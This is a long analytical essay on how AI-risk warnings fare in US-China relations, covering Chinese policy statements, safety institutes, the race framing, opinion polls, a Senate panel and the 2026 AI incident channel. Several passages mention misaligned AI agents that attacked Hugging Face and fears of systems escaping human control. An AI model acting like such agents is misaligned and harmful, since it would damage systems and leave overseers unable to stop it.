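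In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. A year later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it should cover. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's leadership, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, AI brings unprecedented risks and needs technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

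Xi Jinping went further on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) makes four main points, the second of which is about risk. Xi asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Right after that, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that usually refers to American restrictions in Chinese speeches. Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

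In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies Xi's remark at the conference as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. The Chinese text uses *shikong* ("loss of control"), which is less ambiguous than *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". Still, the remark is half a sentence in a speech mostly about growth, openness and help for developing countries, and Xi did not say how control might be lost or how likely that was.

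*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists Xi's remark first, as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. The memo's quotation joins the opening of one of Xi's sentences to the end of the next. This keeps his basic meaning, but it makes loss of control sound like the main point of his response to rapid progress in AI, when he had first mentioned better oversight and development for the good of humanity. The memo is useful as a list of dated statements, but MIRI chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate.

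### Framework 2.0 and the safety association

The most detailed official account of AI risk in China is version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued it with help from laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. The new material in this version covers falling demand for labour, criminal use of open models, and AI that helps terrorists to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

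An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control and says that humans must keep the final decision at critical stages. Its proposed countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The document also uses "loss of control" to describe dangerous knowledge of weapons reaching the wrong people, so a search for the phrase would overstate how much of the text is about runaway systems.

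The framework is not binding, but four months after publishing an earlier version, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, later came into force. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A standard on loss of control is less certain to follow. Sheehan and Singer point out that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules.

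China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted publicly in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute after comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark. The Third Plenum endorsed AI safety as a goal the next month, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute. CnAISDA was formed as a network that includes most of the important candidates, so the government did not have to pick one.

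Its leading figures include Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced it to foreign audiences. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao said that AI would be like a new species far more powerful than humans, and that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi has praised him in a public letter, so listeners could hardly dismiss him as a mouthpiece for American companies.

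By June 2025 CnAISDA had no apparent staff, budget or research teams of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. The word order in its name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

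### Diplomatic positioning or real concern

Sceptics take these features as a sign that China talks about AI safety mainly to get a seat at international meetings. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, even though the experts who run it are sincerely worried. Xi's speech also served a diplomatic purpose, celebrating a new Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, observes that Chinese leaders have more reason to show concern now that their companies' models are close to the best in the world, but that the requirements on those models remain modest.

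*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, collects differing impressions from visitors to the Shanghai conference. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Companies developing advanced models treated safety as a matter of compliance, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people also told Graylin that American chip restrictions make safety worse, because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. Chinese companies have an interest in making that argument, but it could still be correct.

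Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking since the previous year. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo was mostly describing safety researchers and institutes, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies, so both accounts can be accurate. Triolo also notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most capable evaluator of advanced models in China, but there is little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, or that a bad result would stop the release.

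Much of this activity is aimed at people in China, which is the best reply to the charge that it is diplomatic theatre. The Cyberspace Administration launched Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, where China promoted a different initiative. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three senior scientists who give their warnings mostly in Chinese, many of them in speeches to wholly Chinese audiences with no publicity abroad.

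Sincere warnings do not always lead to much work on safety. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He later said the answer to a sharper spear is a stronger shield, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best testing for dangerous capabilities. Logogram describes some of the scientists' ideas as vague and suggests that a few Chinese experts may speak about safety to join an international circle of far-sighted thinkers, which could equally be said of some Western experts.

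There is good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists believe a version of the AI safety message and that their language has reached China's top leadership. The evidence that this has changed what companies must do is much weaker. The clearest sign would be a rule requiring developers to test advanced models for loss of control before release, enforced by a body that can block a release. China already has the means to enforce such a rule, since companies must file their models with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards, as China Media Project explains.

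### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of the same scientists meet Western colleagues in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial forum similar to the Pugwash conferences of Soviet and American scientists. Yao is one of its main conveners. The major signatories of its 2024 statement also included Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024).

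In October 2023 the group asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It also recommended immediately shutting down any system that crossed certain red lines, along with every copy of it. Developers would have to convince regulators beforehand that their systems would not cross those lines. The 2024 statement said that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", and noted that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear war.

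These requests are much more specific than the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which makes it easier to look for an effect. Yao and Xue, who signed two of the dialogue's first three statements, later helped build CnAISDA. The document presented at its launch calls for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version has "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese version mentions only early warning. The document also encourages countries to invest more in safety research but gives no figure.

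The dialogue's members and some of its vocabulary therefore reached a body with government support, though the dialogue's most demanding requests became milder on the way. The dialogue may not have been the cause. Yao, Xue and Zeng could present the same ideas at domestic conferences and through their government contacts, and Chinese scientists had also signed the 2023 extinction statement and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. The similarity between Xi's 2026 call for early warning and the launch document is weaker evidence still, since the Politburo had already asked for risk warnings in 2025 and outsiders don't know who drafted either text.

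Such meetings have continued as official relations worsened. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writes that recent unofficial dialogues have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, and that many experts on both sides have similar fears. Xiao works at a Tsinghua centre that takes part in such talks and naturally values them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that in March 2026 researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate the most advanced AI.

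### The contest to name the main risk

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), republished by the same Tsinghua centre, Dong Ting asks why countries go back to competing after their experts agree about AI risk at conferences. Dong's answer is that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and climate change has measurable indicators, but nobody can prove to everyone whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover. Whoever persuades the others to accept one definition gains influence over the rules that follow from it.

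Dong argues that the American emphasis on existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthiness, which suits their experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise promote the safety problems they are best at solving.

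This would explain why a Chinese official might resist a warning without doubting the science behind it. Accepting that loss of control is the main danger could mean accepting that Americans, who have written most about it, should lead the response. This explanation also fits the history of CnAISDA, through which Chinese experts took up a foreign idea after giving it a Chinese institution and name.

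Dong's argument has limits. A definition can serve someone's interests and still be correct, and Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards are necessary however people define the risk. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less helpful than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed about what a bomb could do and still raced for decades. The breach at Hugging Face in 2026, a year after Dong wrote, gave the United States and China a real incident to examine.

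Dong does not think that one global definition is achievable or necessary, and would let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other. After Shanghai, Graylin offered more immediate advice, expecting Chinese authorities to be more receptive to joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about runaway systems. Neither country has to accept the other's theory of AI to oppose such misuse. But this cooperation could still leave both governments without a plan for a system that its own developers can't stop.

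## AI as a race with China

A warning that AI is dangerous can persuade people to build it faster. Someone who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may decide that the worst outcome is for a hostile government to get it first, and in the United States the government people have in mind is nearly always China's.

### From a dangerous technology to a dangerous rival

Suppose a scientist tells a Senate committee that AI could soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and asks for rules. A senator who believes her could reason like this:

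1. AI will be powerful enough to do enormous harm.
2. Something that powerful is a weapon, and it gives its owner power over other countries.
3. China is building it too, and its government would use it worse than ours.
4. The United States must therefore have it first.
5. Rules that slow American companies help China, so they are part of the danger.

The scientist made only the first of these claims. The senator added the rest from what he already thought about China, and a more frightening warning would only make him more certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner reasons similarly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He expects superintelligence to be the "most powerful weapon" ever developed and fears that authoritarian governments would use it for conquest. He also thinks a lead is good for safety, because rivals in a close race would both abandon caution.

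This reasoning works for a weapon that its owner can control. If an AI system escaped human control, the fact that an American company had built it would not make people in Ohio any safer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks why Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The race frame therefore suits the fear of misuse much better than the fear of losing control. If a message names both dangers, as Bengio's speech to the Security Council did, the senator can respond to misuse and ignore loss of control.

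A Chinese official who hears the scientist ask for a slowdown can also take her warning as a message about a rival. He thinks American companies are ahead and will stay ahead if everyone slows down equally. Some of the Americans who want a slowdown also want to keep advanced chips out of China, which would slow China more. He concludes that the slowdown is meant to hold his country back. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, Beijing will ask what that cooperation is supposed to look like.

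Some Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese caution. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So people in both countries can dismiss a warning as the other side's strategy without looking at any evidence about AI.

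### How the race frame spread in Washington

Writers described AI as a contest before the current rivalry over it. Among more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, the number that did so grew, with phrases such as "arms race" or "Sputnik moment", but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most of the writers wanted to explain the state of the world. In the United States, those who used such language to demand change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. These figures cover any contest, including one between two companies, so they don't measure fear of China alone.

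The publication Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.

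People who feared an AI catastrophe also helped to spread the frame. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was one of the officials involved. After ChatGPT came out the next month, some officials came to believe that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep a permanent advantage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that shaped this thinking. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, so the magazine is criticising a policy that its funder's grants helped to produce.

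American officials still described AI as a race with China after the change of president in 2025, but their policy changed. Biden's officials wanted to win by denying China chips. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and it calls for fewer regulations. The race frame has therefore been used to justify both withholding chips and selling them. It leaves the choice of policy open, but everyone has to argue about whether their policy would beat China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America has said it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

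### The case for the frame

Companies that profit from fear of China may still be right about the danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, can shape the rules for it.

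Defenders of the race frame also doubt that Beijing would keep to an agreement. Each government would need a way to check the other's laboratories and data centres, and a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first. Dario Amodei once told ChinaTalk that the usual objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead, was "absolutely correct". He wanted the United States to stay ahead partly because he didn't trust authoritarian governments with powerful AI, and partly because a close race would leave less room for safety. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who manages relations with China on AI, told a House committee in September 2026 that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

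These arguments support keeping a lead, but the lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it is willing to give up some of it to proceed more cautiously.

### The case against it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the Transformer article, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the story is false but could become self-fulfilling, because a government that believes its rival is racing will race too.

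Chinese policy is evidence against the claim that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI across the economy. China's economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. In the current Five-Year Plan, the government says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the party sees AI as a tool for meeting economic, political and social goals in five years' time. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require.

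This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence that there is no race, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a company can do so without orders from the state. Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling applies whatever China originally planned. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting in 2025 told Samm Sacks that the American Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it shows how American talk of dominance can weaken the people in China whose support a joint agreement would need.

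Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the United States is in a race with China but argues that safety rules would barely affect it. The blog estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that the rules safety advocates actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. A pause would set the United States back far more, but the group Pause AI asks for one under an international treaty that China would also sign. If these estimates are roughly right, the senator can keep his views on China and still vote for safety testing. They are one writer's estimates, though, and a slowdown of the kind proposed in 2026 would affect the race more than testing would.

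The race frame can also do harm unrelated to AI policy. "China" may mean a government, a company, a visiting scientist or a neighbour with Chinese grandparents, and suspicion of one can spread to the others, as critics of the phrase "Chinese virus" also feared. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese economic espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

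### An experiment from 2019

Researchers tested messages about the race well before most people had used a chatbot. In a survey experiment published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every respondent first read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then went straight to the questions. The others read one of three short news articles:

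| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

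Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people agreed weakly with both investing more in military AI and cooperating. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so someone's view on military AI barely predicted their view on cooperation. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment. GovAI concluded that many people didn't see the policies as conflicting.

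The articles had little effect, except for Musk's warning about the arms race. People who read it agreed 27% less that the United States should invest more in military AI, and were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. GovAI advised that a message about the dangers of a race should spell out the trade-off, because people who don't notice it see no need to choose between the policies.

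That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. A 27% fall in agreement does not mean that 27 in every 100 people changed sides, and agreement was weak to begin with. The experiment also made six comparisons (three articles, two statements each). If none of the articles had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Hawking's article made the same argument about war and had no comparable effect. Perhaps Musk was the better messenger, the appeal to humanity distracted readers from the war, or the result was due to chance.

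The design also makes it hard to judge the effect of the race frame. All participants, including those who saw no article, had read about the arms race, so the pro-nationalist article could add little. The fact that it didn't change opinions doesn't show that talk of a race is harmless.

### Why polls on the race seem to disagree

Both sides of the argument can quote more recent polls. In spring 2025, the think tank RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI, and concluded in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) that the public agreed with the White House that the race was a must-win. A year later, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported almost the opposite from a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans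 think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, had results between these two.

| Survey | What people rated or chose | Must they give something up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership, from 0 to 10 | No | 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of American leadership, in words | No | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
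| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or the lead over China | Yes | A majority chose stricter rules |

Much of the gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% comes from which answers each organisation counted. RAND's figure includes people who picked 6 out of 10, just above the middle of the scale, and they would probably tell Pew that leadership is "somewhat" important. Pew's figure leaves out the "somewhat" answers, and adding them raises it to 77%.

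The Change Research result differs because voters had to choose. When a question offers no alternative to leading, voters can support it without giving anything up. In another Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress, but most also preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. The same person could hold all of these views, so the polls in the table don't necessarily conflict.

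The forced choice comes closest to what a politician has to decide, but its wording favors stricter rules. The lead is only *potentially* lost, while the rules sound certain, and voters can imagine whichever rules they like best. A question that named a specific rule and a specific loss, such as Chinese models overtaking American ones within a year, might get a different answer.

Views also differ by party. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people over 64 giving that answer and 26% of those under 30. But Swartz found that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the US lead was at stake.

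Americans also disagree with their president about who is ahead. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. GovAI found a smaller gap in 2019, when 52% rated China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46% said the same of US research. This matters for AI safety messages because people who believe their country is already behind may hear a call to slow down as a call to give up.

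### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with two scientists from North America, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. Two scientists from China, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video. Both are leading figures in China's AI safety association. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four agreed that warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity were not overstated. Zeng said that current systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Xue blamed the weakness of international rules on uncertainty about the risks and on tension between the United States and China.

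Critics attacked Bernie Sanders's planned discussion with Beijing AI experts before it took place. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026), Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated, and he objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries". Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, pointed to Tsinghua University's ties to the Communist Party and complained that China had just blocked Meta from buying the AI company Manus. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

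These critics were reacting to the messengers, since they could not yet have heard the message. But in March Sanders had also proposed a federal ban on new data centres, which gave his opponents a real policy to attack. A scientist from Beijing who endorses a warning may reassure listeners who ask whether China takes the danger seriously, but alarm those who already suspect that the warning serves China's interests.

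Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported. Trump met Xi in Beijing two weeks later, and they agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent, who had criticised the panel, told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". Above all, he wanted to keep advanced models away from criminals and other groups outside government control. So he was willing to talk to China about AI risk, as long as his government chose the participants and the topic.

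On the Chinese side, Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, praised the panel as sound and grounded in evidence. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong also proposed that the two governments jointly write tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. One friendly essay from Hong Kong is little evidence of what mainland readers or officials think.

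### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei's position changed in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group of systems might behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

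He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not insist on this order, but a Chinese reader could easily conclude that democratic countries would set the rules before inviting China to join.

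The essay also framed AI as a race with China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, though he accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He supported continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against copying American models through their outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These positions are consistent if the aim is to slow everyone down while the United States stays ahead, but from Beijing that plan looks much like the one the suspicious official had imagined.

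The next day, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said the essay was "packed with containment provisions" and called it a Cold War playbook. Trump also rejected the call that day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

朱 and 王 (2026), in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, a report for China's state broadcaster, write that on Monday 14 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about American AI companies that call China's AI development a threat to the United States. They quote the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as criticising people who *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi*, or "spread all kinds of threat narratives". This wording suggests that he was objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat. In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which an English reader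 could easily mistake for a dismissal of the risks of AI.

Guo was therefore most likely rejecting the claim that China is dangerous rather than the claim that AI is. His phrase "all kinds of" could cover both, but the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage the security risks of AI, which suggests that the government considers those risks real. Chinese editors had removed the passages about their government from Amodei's earlier essay. This time, the response in China focused on similar passages and paid much less attention to his argument about runaway agents.

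### One agreement with two names

Xi visited Washington later that month. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes the channel as being for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes both as being about artificial intelligence.

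Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own term. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" for future systems far beyond human ability. Somebody who reads "SI incident" in that sense might expect the US-China channel to go unused until such a system exists, but it will most likely first be used when an ordinary AI agent breaks into a website.

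Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not specify which incidents would count. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

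Neither government promised to slow down. Xi said at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump said that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead. Aschenbrenner had argued that every month of lead would matter for safety, but Trump had no plans to use the lead he claimed for caution.

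The presidents met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement included the new agreement, so each side can remember it differently. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology almost completely good, but said "we have to watch it".

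A few days later Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might not keep control of superintelligence, even though he had earlier used the race frame. In January 2025, as head of Scale AI, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win the AI war.

### Whether rivalry blocked the warning

Despite the rivalry, the two presidents discussed the dangers of AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, and officials who had attacked contact with Chinese scientists in April were negotiating with China by September. Their agreements to talk about risks, report accidents and keep humans involved in military decisions would not make either country fall behind in the race. The slowdown Amodei proposed might have, and neither government accepted it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel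 reported by VOA that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

This suggests that rivalry limited what the governments agreed to do more than what they were willing to hear. The safety message may have done little to bring about even the channel. The attack on Hugging Face and the danger of mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack gave both governments practical reasons to want one. They were also working on better crisis communications between their armed forces, and a line for AI accidents fits easily into that work.

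Washington may also have reasons other than rivalry with China to resist regulation. Trump objects to rules that would "stifle" AI, and he might object even if China had no AI industry. Bessent fears that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Proposing a law that requires American companies to report serious incidents would help to test these explanations, because the law would hardly slow the companies down, it would give China no advantage, and the channel can't work properly without it. If Washington still refuses to pass it, competition with China is probably not the main obstacle.

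## The international AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Most governments depend on AI built by American or Chinese companies and take no part when the United States and China negotiate. Since 2023 many of them have discussed AI at international summits instead. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, and a summit in Seoul followed in May 2024. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

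### What the governments signed

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control. This is close to the AI safety message, but the governments promised only research and cooperation and set no limits on developers. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did India, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

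According to an early count in Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the final statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), praises the earlier summits for their work on safety but does not mention catastrophic harm. The American and British complaints were nearly opposite. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute that week, objected that the statement did too little about national security.

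The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The closest passage covers "secure and trusted AI" and recommends, among other things, industry-led voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The United States and Britain signed this time, along with China and Russia. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

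| Summit | Catastrophic harm in the final text | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Most countries, which Britain had not invited |
| Paris, 2025 | Not mentioned | 58 countries (early count), the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Not mentioned | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye and others |

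### What developing countries asked for

Most of the African, Asian and Latin American ministers who spoke in New Delhi wanted the means to build and use AI. William Kabogo, Kenya's minister for the digital economy, said access had to include affordable computing power, data, skills and research, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026). He also asked for systems that speak Kiswahili and other African languages, because AI "cannot be truly democratic if it doesn't reflect the diversity of humanity". Botswana's assistant minister, Shawn Ntlhaile, asked India and other countries to help adapt their technology to local needs.

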